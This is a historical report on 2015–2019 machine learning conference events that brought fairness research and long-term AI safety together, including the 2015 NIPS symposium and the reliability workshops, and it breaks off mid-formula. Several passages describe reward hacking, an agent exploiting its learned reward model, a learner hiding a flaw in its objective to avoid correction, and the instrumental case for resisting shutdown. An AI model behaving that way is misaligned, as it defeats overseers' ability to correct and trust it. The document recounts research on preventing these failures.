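# Machine learning conference events that combined societal impact, reliability and long-term AI safety, 2015–2019

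## Two research communities and the conferences they shared

Between 2015 and 2019, researchers ran a handful of events at the two main machine learning conferences that covered two kinds of concern. Some participants studied harm from machine learning already in use, such as a hiring model that ranks women lower or a lender that cannot explain a refusal. Others studied how people could control AI systems far more capable than themselves, which nobody had yet built. The organisers combined these subjects in different ways, including separate panels on one evening, a common technical vocabulary, a broad ethics heading and, in 2019, an explicit attempt to translate between the two groups. It is harder to establish whether the researchers themselves met.

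The conferences are NIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems, which became NeurIPS in 2018) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). NIPS meets in December and ICML in summer. At both, most of the main programme consists of papers that researchers submit and a committee selects. In its workshop book, NIPS (2014) reported 414 accepted papers out of 1,678 submissions, along with six invited talks. Two days of workshops followed the main programme. The events on society and safety took place on these workshop days and did not go through the main programme's paper selection.

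### Symposia, workshops and who chose them

A workshop is a one-day meeting attached to the conference and run by its own organisers. NIPS (2015) called for workshop proposals that would provide "an informal forum" with a medium-sized audience, a fairly narrow topic and plenty of debate. The workshop chairs, Borja Balle and Marco Cuturi, promised to favour workshops that reserved time for panels or open discussion, accepted contributed work, and had organisers and speakers who were "both NIPS insiders and outsiders".

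Symposia at NIPS were more prestigious than workshops, and there were fewer of them. NIPS brought the format back in 2015 "as an experiment", and the general chairs, Corinna Cortes of Google and Neil Lawrence of the University of Sheffield, took the proposals themselves. In its call for symposia, NIPS (2015) asked for a single broad theme of interest to the main audience, recommended a programme of invited speakers, and offered a Thursday slot from 3 pm to 9 pm with space for around 1,200 people. There were three symposia and thirty-eight workshops that year, according to NIPS's *Online Videos* (2015). In 2016 one chair, Ralf Herbrich, took charge of both formats. NIPS (2016) announced that most workshop rooms would hold up to 300 people and the symposium rooms up to 1,300, except for one that would hold 4,500.

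The organisers of these events choose who gives invited talks and who sits on panels, where several people take questions from a moderator and the audience. Researchers submit contributed papers in response to a call for papers, a public text in which the organisers state their topics and invite submissions. At workshops, these papers are short and lightly reviewed. Invited talks and panels are good evidence of whom the organisers wanted to hear from, but contributed papers are better evidence of which other researchers considered the subject part of their field.

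NIPS paid no travel costs for symposium or workshop speakers. Organisers could give free registration to two people per symposium in 2015, or four per workshop day, and NIPS noted that some past workshops had found other funding to bring in outside speakers. A philosopher or lawyer with no other reason to attend a machine learning conference might well depend on such funding.

### The fairness community

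Moritz Hardt of IBM Research and Solon Barocas of Princeton organised the workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) at NIPS in Montreal on 12 December 2014. It was one of eighteen workshops running at once. In this report, "the fairness community" means the researchers who gathered around FAT/ML and its successors.

Hardt and Barocas presented the workshop, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, as a response to a White House review. President Obama had ordered the 90-day review of "big data" at the start of 2014, and the reviewers warned that decisions based on data could discriminate "even in the absence of discriminatory intent". They called for more technical expertise to prevent this. The abstract on the workshop's NeurIPS page follows up on that request with questions for machine learning researchers. The first two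 are how a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan) can stay accurate without discriminatory bias, and what would count as a formal definition of fairness. The others are whether a classifier still works once the public knows which signals it relies on, and how someone could test an existing classifier for compliance with a policy.

The best account of the day is *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014), a post on mathbabe, the blog of Cathy O'Neil, a data scientist who sat on the closing panel. O'Neil was sympathetic to the event, and she missed the first talks because two flights were cancelled. Michael Tschantz reported experiments with Anupam Datta that used fake web users with clean browsers to see what Google showed them. Users who differed only in stated gender saw very different job advertisements,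 and the "men" saw far more for coaching towards jobs paying over $200,000. Sorelle Friedler described a way to repair unfair rankings by ranking people within their own group and then using only each person's percentile. O'Neil observed that this amounts to affirmative action, and approved. Ed Felten and Josh Kroll proposed encrypted records that would prove an organisation had applied the same algorithm to everyone, and David Robinson and Harlan Yu talked about their work with civil rights groups in Washington.

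All of this concerned systems that companies and governments were already using or could use immediately. FAT/ML later met at other conferences, and a separate conference followed in New York in February 2018. According to Benthall's *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018*, the organisers described it as building on FAT/ML and similar workshops.

### The safety community

The safety community consists of the researchers and institutes working on the long-term control of advanced AI. Some of its institutions existed before 2014, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, where Benja Fallenstein worked on the mathematics of "Friendly AI". *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014), by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, brought the community's concerns to the public. Bostrom argues that machines much cleverer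 than people could turn out extremely well or catastrophically, and that the difference between those outcomes is so large that research on keeping such machines to human aims should come first.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston organisation founded the year before, held a four-day meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The programme in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on the economy, on when and how human-level AI might arrive, on an "intelligence explosion" (a runaway rise in machine ability), and on law and ethics. The organising committee included all three founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Google and Microsoft. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, funded the meeting with FLI and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. No press attended, and FLI shared nobody's remarks without permission, so outsiders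 have little beyond the programme and some slides.

Elon Musk, who had spoken at the meeting, soon gave $10 million for a grant programme. CSER (2015) announced that most of it would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. On 1 July FLI chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants to receive about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). Their projects ranged from aligning superintelligent systems with human values (Fallenstein) to human control of weapons (Heather Roff) and systems that explain their decisions (Manuela Veloso). The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER received £1 million between them.

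Open Philanthropy, the foundation that added $1,186,000 to Musk's funding, considered these the first grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It was pleased with the result, but it had found significantly fewer very strong proposals in the first round than FLI's estimate implied, and it thought deep learning, the most active part of AI research, was somewhat under-represented among the winners. FLI gave a more positive account of the year, though it was describing the success of its own campaign. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, writes that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, but "that all changed quickly".

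Besides superintelligence, the Puerto Rico meeting covered jobs, liability and weapons, which took up half of its sessions. The Future of Humanity Institute described the subject as "short and long-term issues". No session dealt with discrimination. None of the people O'Neil names at FAT/ML appears in FLI's caption to the group photograph taken in Puerto Rico about three weeks later. Two guest lists are weak evidence about two fields, but the absence is striking for a meeting with law and ethics on its programme.

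### Near-term and long-term, and why researchers dispute the pair

The Puerto Rico meeting also produced an influential statement of the division. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), written with input from people at the meeting, divides the research it calls for into short-term and long-term priorities. The short-term priorities cover unemployment and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, and engineering research on making systems behave as intended. The long-term priorities are based on the possibility of systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. In this section, "near-term concerns" means harms from machine learning already in use, such as discrimination, loss of privacy, job loss and unclear legal liability. "Long-term safety" means work on keeping much more capable future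 AI systems under human control and aligned with human aims.

The short-term and long-term halves overlap on technical topics. Russell and colleagues put verification, which means proving that a system meets its formal requirements, in both. In the short-term half they also retell a textbook example in which a robot vacuum cleaner, told to collect as much dirt as possible, dumps its dirt out and collects it again. Researchers now call this reward hacking, which means scoring highly on a stated objective in a way its designer did not intend. It is a nuisance in a present-day vacuum cleaner, but the same mistake in a far more capable machine is a central fear of the safety community.

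Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, go further and argue that the two terms do harm. They say the distinction conflates how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. These can occur in any combination. Research on how today's scoring systems could entrench inequality for generations, for example, concerns a long-term effect of a near-term technology, so it fits neither label. Prunkl and Whittlestone also think the labels make people misread one another. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with survey data showing that experts did not expect superhuman machines soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on when they would arrive.

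Prunkl and Whittlestone have a stake in their criticism, because they worked at institutes in Oxford and Cambridge with a strong interest in the far future and place their own research in the neglected middle. The criticism still seems right. They accept that researchers have different priorities, and they report hostility between the two sides, with one calling the other's worries a distraction. The old terms remain useful for events from 2015 to 2019 mainly because organisers built programmes around them.

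### Five tests for whether the communities met

The fairness and safety communities can mix, or have contact with each other, to different degrees. Five tests distinguish these degrees, and an imaginary workshop can illustrate each test.

1. Both topics are on the programme. The workshop has a morning session on biased parole scores and an afternoon session on superhuman AI.
2. Speakers come from both communities. A FAT/ML organiser talks in the morning and a MIRI mathematician in the afternoon.
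3. People speak on the other community's subject. The FAT/ML organiser stays for the afternoon panel and argues with the mathematician about reward hacking.
4. Authors and attendees come from both. Fairness researchers wrote nine of the twenty accepted papers, and safety researchers wrote eight.
5. Joint work follows. A year later the two speakers publish a paper together, or organise the next workshop.

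An event can easily pass the first test. "Near-term" includes jobs and liability, on which economists and lawyers usually speak, so a programme may cover both halves without anyone from the fairness community attending. The fourth test is hard to apply to a symposium of invited talks, which may have no contributed papers, and conferences do not ordinarily count their audiences by research field. For the fifth test, Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, prefer co-authorship to citation as a measure because it shows people working together. Co-authorship is a demanding standard, though, and a joint paper does not prove that a particular panel led to it.

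Most of these tests depend on knowing which community each speaker belongs to. It is fairest to judge speakers by their published work and affiliation up to the date of the event, though some fit both communities and many fit neither. The date matters because a researcher's record could change within months. The participants' biographies from the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) describe Paul Christiano as a doctoral student in theoretical computer science who blogs about AI and philanthropy. By July he was leading a project in FLI's grant programme on value learning, which means inferring what people want from their behaviour or feedback. The same biographies describe Thomas Dietterich as a founder of machine learning and president of the main AI association, with no mention of safety. By July he too had an FLI grant, for systems that detect when they cannot handle a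 new situation. One grant does not make him a member of the safety community, but it would be odd to ignore it when classifying him as a speaker that December.

The later divide between AI safety and AI ethics researchers may be a poor guide to the 2015–2019 events. Roytburg and Miller found a clear divide in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, where 83.1% of co-authorship ties joined people in the same category. They classified papers by counting safety and ethics keywords, then scored researchers by their papers. The divide is less sharp than that percentage suggests, since just over half of the researchers with two or more papers came out as "mixed". More importantly, their data begin after the last of these events. In early 2015, FAT/ML had met only once and Open Philanthropy was still calling AI safety research a "nascent field", so it is doubtful how much of a divide existed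 yet.

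## The 2015 NIPS symposium: near-term and long-term panels in one evening

The first joint event was held largely because machine learning researchers worried about their reputation. In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a company that aimed to build general AI, for a rumoured £400 million, and the media began asking how far off superintelligence was. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind and read Bostrom's book, said "We are summoning the demon". This seemed ridiculous to researchers whose systems had only begun to recognise speech and objects well.

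Neil Lawrence recalls a conversation at the banquet after NIPS 2014, where a few researchers discussed how all this talk might affect their work. They had different ideas about which issues mattered, but agreed that the people building these systems should join the debate, because otherwise someone else would speak for them. Lawrence cared most about data and privacy, and later wrote about them for the *Guardian*.

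Lawrence was a general chair of NIPS the following year. The 2015 committee feared that large topics such as deep learning would dominate the conference, and revived symposia partly to give such topics their own sessions. Lawrence had been the last person to chair symposia, in 2011. The committee chose Algorithms Among Us as one of its three symposia, and Lawrence sat on the first panel.

### The organisers and their sponsor

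*Algorithms Among Us*, the official conference listing by Michael Osborne, Adrian Weller and Murray Shanahan, gave the symposium's time as Thursday 10 December 2015, from 3 pm to 9 pm. Osborne, of Oxford, studied how computers were changing the labour market and had already run three NIPS workshops. Weller was a machine learning researcher at Cambridge who had held senior trading jobs at banks. Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, had been scientific adviser to the film *Ex Machina*.

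Two of the three, Shanahan and Osborne, had links to the safety community before they proposed the event. When CSER announced a seminar by Shanahan on AI risk in February 2015, it mentioned that he had been on the organising committee for the Puerto Rico meeting. *Research priorities*, the statement by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark that followed that meeting, thanks both men for "valuable feedback".

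Mallah ran AI research at Cambridge Semantics, a software company, and was a member of FLI. Conn (2015), in *NIPS Symposium 2015*, announced that FLI was co-sponsoring the symposium and thanked him for helping the official organisers set it up. On CSER's page with the timed programme, *NIPS 2015* (2015), the organisers thank Mallah as well as Ariel Conn and Victoria Krakovna of FLI for help with organising and the website.

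FLI's involvement affects how far one can trust the accounts of the evening. One of the most detailed is by Conn. Another, *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* (Krakovna, 2015), is by a co-founder of FLI who says that she helped to organise the symposium. The third, *NIPS 2015 by the day* (2015), is by an attendee who had come to present a poster at a healthcare workshop. These notes are a useful check on the other two accounts, but they stop at the dinner break.

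### Four areas, without discrimination

The organisers wanted machine learning researchers to consider the present and future consequences of their work. In the call, which appears in Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015), they named the areas of "privacy, military robotics, employment, and liability". Their reason was partly defensive, as they argued that researchers had to take part in public discussion "so as not to become the victim of it", which they thought had happened in genetic engineering. The attendee also saw an element of "self preservation" in the size of the crowd.

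Discrimination is not among the four areas, which is surprising because Hardt and Barocas had run a workshop on it, FAT/ML, at the same conference in the same city a year before. Employment is one of the four, but the symposium was concerned with machines taking people's jobs. NeurIPS also lists employment among the fields of "consequential decision-making" that worried the FAT/ML organisers, who were concerned with models that decide who gets a job.

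The omission looks more like a result of the organisers' circle than a deliberate exclusion. The four areas closely match the near-term concerns that the safety community had already listed before the symposium. Jobs, liability and weapons had all been on the programme in Puerto Rico, and Russell and colleagues had included them, with privacy, among their short-term priorities.

Long-term safety took up most of the evening, although it is not one of the four areas either. The sessions ran for four and a half hours, of which the near-term talks and panel took an hour and a half.

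| Panel | Moderator | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term issues, 3.50 pm | Michael Osborne | Thomas Dietterich, Ian Kerr, Erik Brynjolfsson, Finale Doshi-Velez, Neil Lawrence, Cynthia Dwork |
| Human-level AI: if, how and when, 5 pm | Murray Shanahan | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Gary Marcus, Shane Legg, Thomas Dietterich |
| Research priorities for beneficial AI, 7.40 pm | Adrian Weller | Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng, Nick Bostrom, Cynthia Dwork, Percy Liang, Richard Mallah, Shane Legg, Thomas Dietterich |

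### The afternoon: jobs, blame and unclear objectives

After a ten-minute overview from Dietterich, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT argued that the world had entered a second machine age. He said that the machines of the industrial revolution had replaced muscle power and complemented people, whereas computers now supply mental power and might replace people. He showed graphs of income trends in the United States, which the attendee found "horrifying and enraging". According to Conn, Brynjolfsson said that technology was improving faster than skills, organisations and institutions could adapt, so business as usual would not work.

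Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, followed with legal puzzles. A manufacturer is usually liable for a defective product, but if a self-driving car steers into a wall to avoid a child, as it was programmed to do, it is unclear that the car is defective. A court might apply an old principle that people who knowingly enter a risky activity accept the risk, and Kerr asked whether riding in such a car counts. He also asked whom to trust when a diagnostic program disagrees with a doctor. Most people would instinctively choose the doctor, but that is harder to defend if the program has provably made fewer mistakes.

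The near-term panel then discussed how to make machine learning as beneficial as possible. The attendee mostly did not record who said what. One panellist thought puzzles about whom a self-driving car should hit were less clear-cut than philosophers suppose, because a real car acts on uncertain information in a fraction of a second and has no time to consult its driver. On jobs, someone observed that automation had long been displacing workers, which did not necessarily make it acceptable, but that arbitrary bans would not be desirable either. Another panellist wanted researchers to extend human abilities instead of copying them.

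The exchange closest to the evening's later subject was about objective functions, the formulas that score how well a machine learning system is doing. One panellist, whom the attendee was fairly sure was Lawrence, said that ethics sometimes has no right answer because nobody knows the objective function, and that encoding one system of values might be a fool's errand. Another replied that there are robust loss functions, which still give acceptable results when the stated objective is somewhat wrong. The panellists were discussing present-day systems, but the problem is very nearly the one that the safety community calls value learning.

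Finale Doshi-Velez, a Harvard professor, said people can still control what they get out of a machine because they can reprogram it if they dislike or do not understand the results. Conn ends her article by asking how long that will be true, which is the safety community's worry. Nobody from FLI or Bostrom's institute was on the panel to ask Doshi-Velez that question.

The attendee's notes don't mention weapons, although the panel's question included military issues with a "perhaps". They don't mention discrimination either, but they cover only some of the points made, so someone may have raised it.

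### Whether to prepare for human-level AI

The second panel debated artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do the full range of tasks people can. LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, said he did not know what "human-level intelligence" meant and thought people overrate how general their own minds are. He argued that human brains are slow at adding numbers and are driven by instincts that evolved for survival. He expected machines to have different strengths and to lack the drives that make people harm one another, and he saw no reason to build self-preservation or curiosity into them.

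This last argument is the weakest part of LeCun's case, since self-preservation might arise without anyone building it in. The standard reply, found in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, is that a machine with almost any goal will achieve more of it by staying switched on, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off even without an instinct for survival. Neither Conn nor Krakovna reports anyone giving that reply at the symposium.

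Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, had previously compared fear of AGI to fear of overpopulation on Mars. At the symposium he replaced Mars with Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system. According to Krakovna, his main argument was that even the best forecasters cannot predict anything five years ahead, so longer-term predictions are useless. He and LeCun also thought that another "AI winter", a long period in which research stalls, was likely. LeCun compared the remaining work to crossing mountains in fog, with some peaks in view and an unknown number hidden behind them.

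Shanahan, who was moderating, replied that if nobody can see beyond five years, then nobody can rule out AGI in twenty. The reply is correct, because Ng's premise supports having no opinion about when AGI will arrive, and he was using it to argue that AGI is very distant. But it does not follow that research should start now, because a possibility that nobody can rule out may still be too remote or too vague to work on.

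Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, thought that AI safety was "both overblown and underemphasized": the media wrongly portrayed the danger as imminent, but the research problems deserved far more thought than they were getting. He said that if a transition of this size might be coming, it was only responsible to start work on its technical, legal and social sides beforehand. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, said that better AI would need preparation even if it fell short of AGI, and that there were already problems with security and risk.

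Ng was glad that other people studied these questions but did not want to spend his own time on them. Conn, Krakovna and the attendee all report this concession, so FLI is not the only source for it.

The panel also argued about whether AGI was worth pursuing. One person questioned what it would add when systems designed for individual tasks already worked very well. Another answered that hand-crafted systems were losing to less engineered ones on some tasks. LeCun and Ng both thought progress depended on unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from data without labelled answers.

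### Jobs return in the evening

The dispute over jobs continued beyond the near-term session. LeCun argued that the world had recovered from the job losses that followed the steam engine. Brynjolfsson and Ng rejected the comparison because technology was now changing much faster. Brynjolfsson accepted that technology had always created jobs as well as destroying them, but he said it was difficult to predict which technologies would matter most or when.

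Conn presents this as a single exchange, though Brynjolfsson and LeCun never sat on the same panel. She may have combined remarks from different sessions, or one of them may have spoken from the audience.

Ng became the strongest advocate of action on unemployment, which he called the biggest challenge. This is in some tension with his view that nobody can forecast five years ahead, but he could reasonably answer that workers were already being displaced, so nobody needed a long-range forecast to see the problem. Marcus had reasoned similarly about security, and it is a good argument for starting with problems that researchers can already observe.

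Speakers mentioned basic income and paying people to go back to school. Several worried that money would not make up for the psychological harm of being out of work. Bostrom was unexpectedly cheerful, and pointed out that aristocrats, children and retired people have managed to enjoy life without a job. But he thought the arrival of thinking machines would be more like the rise of the human species than the invention of the steam engine, and that a superintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever had to make.

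The topic of jobs therefore carried over easily from the near-term half of the evening to the long-term half, because it was already common ground and none of Ng, LeCun and Bostrom belonged to the fairness community.

### After dinner: specifications and research priorities

Bostrom spoke for twenty minutes after dinner, followed by Percy Liang, an assistant professor of computer science at Stanford. Liang's talk was called "On the Elusiveness of a Specification for AI". A specification is a precise statement of what a system should do. Microsoft Research posted a recording of the talk on 4 January 2016.

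Liang also had an FLI grant for related work. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, FLI recommended $255,160 for his project on detecting failures and making systems robust. The project summary starts from the idea that safe deployment needs a description of the desired behaviour based on realistic, testable assumptions. One obstacle is that machine learning methods mostly focus on matching the outputs in their training data. The near-term panel had met the same difficulty about three hours earlier, when it discussed unknown objective functions. Lawrence and Liang had related interests, but the programme put them on different panels.

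The final panel took up the question of what research would be worth starting immediately if human-level AI will eventually succeed. Legg gave the most specific answer that Krakovna reports. He recommended four lines of work:

- *Goal-system stability*: making sure that a system keeps its intended goals as it learns or changes.
- *Interruptibility*: making sure that people can stop a system safely.
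- *Containment*: running a system in a closed environment, or sandbox, where it can do little damage.
- *Formalisation*: turning thought experiments, such as those in *Superintelligence*, into precise problems.

Doshi-Velez, who was not on Legg's panel, remarked that for now people can reprogram a machine if they dislike its results. Legg wanted research on interruptibility to make sure that people could still intervene in later systems.

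### The argument about interpretability

Participants also disagreed about interpretability, meaning how well people can understand why a system produces its outputs. Krakovna does not say when the subject came up, but LeCun, Liang and Dwork appeared together only on the last panel.

The argument began with the supposed trade-off between interpretability and effectiveness, since the models that perform best are often the hardest to understand. LeCun thought the main benefit of an interpretable system was robustness, and that better transfer learning, which applies what a system learned on one task to another, ought to bring the same benefit without any loss of performance. He added that even models reputed to be transparent, such as decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of branching questions, are not necessarily easy to follow.

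Liang disagreed about what interpretability is for. He said that machine learning researchers have to explain their systems to the rest of the world, and that this matters more as the applications become more important. LeCun's proposal does not address this objection, because a bank could have a perfectly robust model and still be unable to tell a customer why it had refused a loan.

Liang's position was familiar to the fairness community. At FAT/ML a year earlier, as O'Neil wrote on mathbabe, Foster Provost had described an algorithm that explains a complicated model's decisions. If the model predicted from someone's Facebook "likes" that the person was gay, the algorithm would list the likes that counted most towards that prediction. The same closing panel had argued about whether the public should be able to see the code behind credit scores. Krakovna, from the safety side, was researching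 interpretability herself. Interpretability was probably the evening's best subject for bringing the two communities together, but nobody who had discussed it at FAT/ML was on the programme.

### Who sat on both panels

Of the symposium's participants, Cynthia Dwork of Microsoft Research came closest to representing the fairness community. In 2012 she, Moritz Hardt and others had published one of the first formal definitions of fairness for algorithms, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. She was also a leading privacy researcher, which is more likely why she was on the near-term panel. Privacy was one of the organisers' four areas, and the panel's brief covered "data issues (privacy and responsibility)" but did not mention discrimination.

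Conn and Krakovna report only one remark from Dwork between them. In the argument about interpretability, she said that researchers needed a clearer definition before they could draw any conclusions. The remark fits her years of work turning vague ideas such as privacy and fairness into mathematics. It was helpful advice, but not specific to discrimination or superhuman AI. Neither writer reports her raising fairness on the long-term panel or responding to Bostrom's argument.

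Only Dwork and Dietterich sat on both the six-member near-term panel and the eight-member priorities panel. The two long-term panels had more members in common. Four of the five people on the human-level AI panel (LeCun, Ng, Legg and Dietterich) returned after a dinner break for the priorities panel, the last of the evening. Dietterich was the only person on all three.

Dwork's place may also have been settled late. Conn's announcement, which FLI published on the day of the symposium, lists nine participants but not her. It also omits Doshi-Velez, Marcus and Mallah, so it may have been incomplete. Without Dwork, Dietterich would have been the only overlap, and he had an FLI grant and no record in fairness research.

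Hardly any of the fairness community was at the symposium, so even a complete overlap would not have brought it into the long-term discussion. Brynjolfsson is an economist, Kerr is a lawyer, and Lawrence was mainly interested in privacy. Hardt and Barocas did not speak, and neither did any of the other researchers O'Neil names as being at the 2014 workshop, including Hannah Wallach, who had talked there about pairing social scientists with machine learning specialists.

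The safety community was much better represented. Among the thirteen panellists, Bostrom, Legg, Dietterich, Brynjolfsson and Mallah appear in the Future of Life Institute's biographies of guests at the Puerto Rico meeting. The near-term half of the programme thus opened with talks by two people who had attended that meeting.

Panel membership is a crude measure of contact between the near-term and long-term groups, because it misses conversations they may have had at the coffee break and dinner. Knowing who contributed papers would have helped somewhat. Conn had announced a poster session, with a call for contributions that would go to FLI's grant winners among others, but the timed programme has no slot for it.

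### How much the speakers agreed

Conn was impressed by how often the participants agreed. She writes that most of them accepted the need to consider safety sooner rather than later, and that they disagreed mainly about when to start the work and hardly at all about whether to do it.

She had reason to see it this way, since she worked for a sponsor that was campaigning to persuade AI researchers of the same view. Four of the eight people on the last panel also had ties to FLI. Mallah was a member, although *Cambridge Semantics' Richard Mallah at NIPS 2015* (Tekchandani, 2015) lists him only by his company job. Liang and Dietterich had FLI grants. So did a research centre that Bostrom led with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015).

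To her credit, Conn reports LeCun's and Ng's objections at length, and the agreement she describes was real. But Ng could agree that somebody ought to study AI safety because this required nothing of him. The disagreement about timing was still substantial, because researchers who think it is too early to work on a problem will choose other work, much as they would if they rejected the problem entirely.

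Conn also claims that the panellists all expected AI to become smarter gradually, with no single dramatic event. The attendee's notes on the second panel include a firm statement of this view, but also a "minor counter-point" that people might one day look back on the moment when computers could read open-ended texts as the turning point. In his book, Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that a machine could go from human level to far beyond it within days or months, so it would be odd if he had agreed without reservations.

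LeCun had proposed a meeting on the future of AI for January 2016 in New York. The disagreement about timing continued at a symposium at New York University that month. The Future of Life Institute reported "much less agreement" there about whether or when human-level AI would arrive. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind hoped for major progress within decades, while Dietterich spoke at length about what remained to be done.

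Lawrence wrote that NIPS attendees had received Algorithms Among Us warmly, and that it had covered both short-term effects and long-term fears. He thought more needed to be done to bridge the arguments of the different fields. The most direct sequel at NIPS was a technical workshop the following year called "Reliable machine learning in the wild". Weller and Liang were among its five organisers, according to Cambridge MLG's *A symposium and workshops at NIPS with MLG organisers* (2016).

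## How the reliability workshops of 2016 and 2017 turned long-term worries into technical questions

"Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" was held at ICML in New York on 23 June 2016, at NIPS in Barcelona on 9 December 2016, and at ICML again on 11 August 2017. The organisers asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has performed well so far will keep doing so when conditions change. Companies selling self-driving cars need an answer to this question, as do researchers who fear superhuman machines. The organisers did not take up the question of when human-level AI might arrive, which speakers at the 2015 symposium had argued about at length.

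The shift to technical questions suited the audience. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, recalls four White House symposia on AI that summer, at which researchers were often "very adamant" that talks should cover only short-term issues. Conn worked for FLI and was not a neutral source, but Ng had been similarly reluctant at the 2015 symposium. Such researchers could work on reliability without accepting any forecast about superintelligence.

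### Three calls for papers

The call for papers for the June 2016 workshop, which Steinhardt (2016) posted as *CfP*, has three headings: robustness to novel or hostile inputs, adaptation to large changes in a system's surroundings, and monitoring, which concerns people's ability to judge whether a system still works and to intervene if it doesn't. The organisers wanted AI systems to be "robust and beneficial in the long run", a phrase close to the title of the research priorities that Russell and colleagues wrote after the Puerto Rico conference.

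Steinhardt's second *CfP* (2016), for the December workshop, added headings for value learning and for awareness, meaning a system's ability to recognise when it can no longer make reliable predictions. For 2017 the organisers renamed value learning "value alignment" and added reward hacking and human factors. The conferences also published their own short abstracts of the workshops, which did not always match the calls.

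| Heading | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | call and abstract | call and abstract | call and abstract |
| Adaptation | call and abstract | call and abstract | call and abstract |
| Monitoring | call and abstract | call and abstract | call; passing mention in abstract |
| Awareness | absent | call and abstract | call and abstract |
| Value learning or value alignment | absent | call only | call only |
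| Reward hacking | absent | absent | call only |
| Human factors | absent | absent | call and abstract |

The June workshop already covered value learning under the heading of adaptation, where the organisers asked how an autonomous agent should act in new contexts "especially given uncertainty about the loss function". In December they removed those words from the adaptation topic and gave value learning its own heading.

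The abstract in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016) is almost the same as the June call. NIPS's page for the December workshop, *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, lists four of the call's five aspects and omits value learning. ICML's 2017 page, also titled *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, omits value alignment and reward hacking. The organisers may simply have wanted a shorter text, since their 2017 call also opens with three main aspects before listing seven topics. Still, anyone who read only the conference websites would have missed the two headings closest to the safety community's fears.

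The wording about the future also became more ordinary. In December the organisers no longer wrote about the long run, but they mentioned systems "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible". The 2017 call contains neither phrase, although it has the most headings on long-term safety.

### The same question at two scales

Workshop organisers helped to write two 2016 research agendas that give examples for most of these headings. Steinhardt co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which sets out five problems: negative side effects, reward hacking, scalable oversight (supervising a system whose work takes a lot of effort to check), safe exploration and distributional shift. Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch of MIRI, two of the June organisers, co-wrote *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues,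 2016).

**Robustness.** Spammers rewrite their messages once they learn how a filter works, so the filter soon receives messages unlike those its designers collected. A much more capable system could itself be the opponent. Amodei and colleagues describe a learning system as an adversary of its own reward function, because it looks for any flaw in the reward that will raise its score. If the reward comes from another learned model, the agent searches for inputs that fool that model, much as a spammer searches for messages that fool the filter.

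Dietterich told Taylor and colleagues about a classifier in his laboratory that identified types of bug from microscope slides with high accuracy. His team had prepared the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was telling them apart by the size of the air bubbles in the slides. A system with awareness would notice that its data did not show whether to classify by bug or by bubble size, and would ask for clarification. Amodei and colleagues imagine the same failure in an agent that runs a power grid. The agent wrongly but confidently concludes that a region is short of power, sends more, and overloads the grid.

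**Adaptation.** A self-driving car developed in a dry climate can respond to its first snow by slowing down and handing control to the driver. An autonomous agent may have nobody to hand control to. Amodei and colleagues suggest that it could run low-stakes experiments, such as trying a potentially dangerous chemical reaction in a controlled setting, but it would have to judge correctly which experiments are safe.

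Engineers at an advertising company can spot a badly behaved system in testing, or replace it and lose some revenue. Taylor and colleagues, by contrast, consider a learner that has a reason to hide a mistake in its objective. It knows its programmers would repair the mistake if they found it, and the repair would make its current goals less likely to be achieved. Legg's proposal at the 2015 symposium for research on interruptibility had a similar aim, and the June organisers asked how to give people tools "to meaningfully intervene".

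Engineers working on near-term systems and safety researchers could therefore work on the same question, but they would not always accept the same answer. Taylor and colleagues wanted guarantees such as no significant mistakes after a certain period. They found conformal prediction, a technique that gives a set of plausible answers containing the right one about 95% of the time, insufficient for this, though it might work very well for a spam filter. A workshop paper could thus make real progress on reliability and still do little for the problem that worried Taylor and Critch.

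### The arithmetic of distributional shift

Distributional shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. Let *P* be the distribution of cases in training and *Q* the distribution in deployment. For a model *f*, a loss function ℓ gives a penalty for each prediction. The expected losses are

$$L_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[\ell(f(x),y)], \qquad L_Q(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

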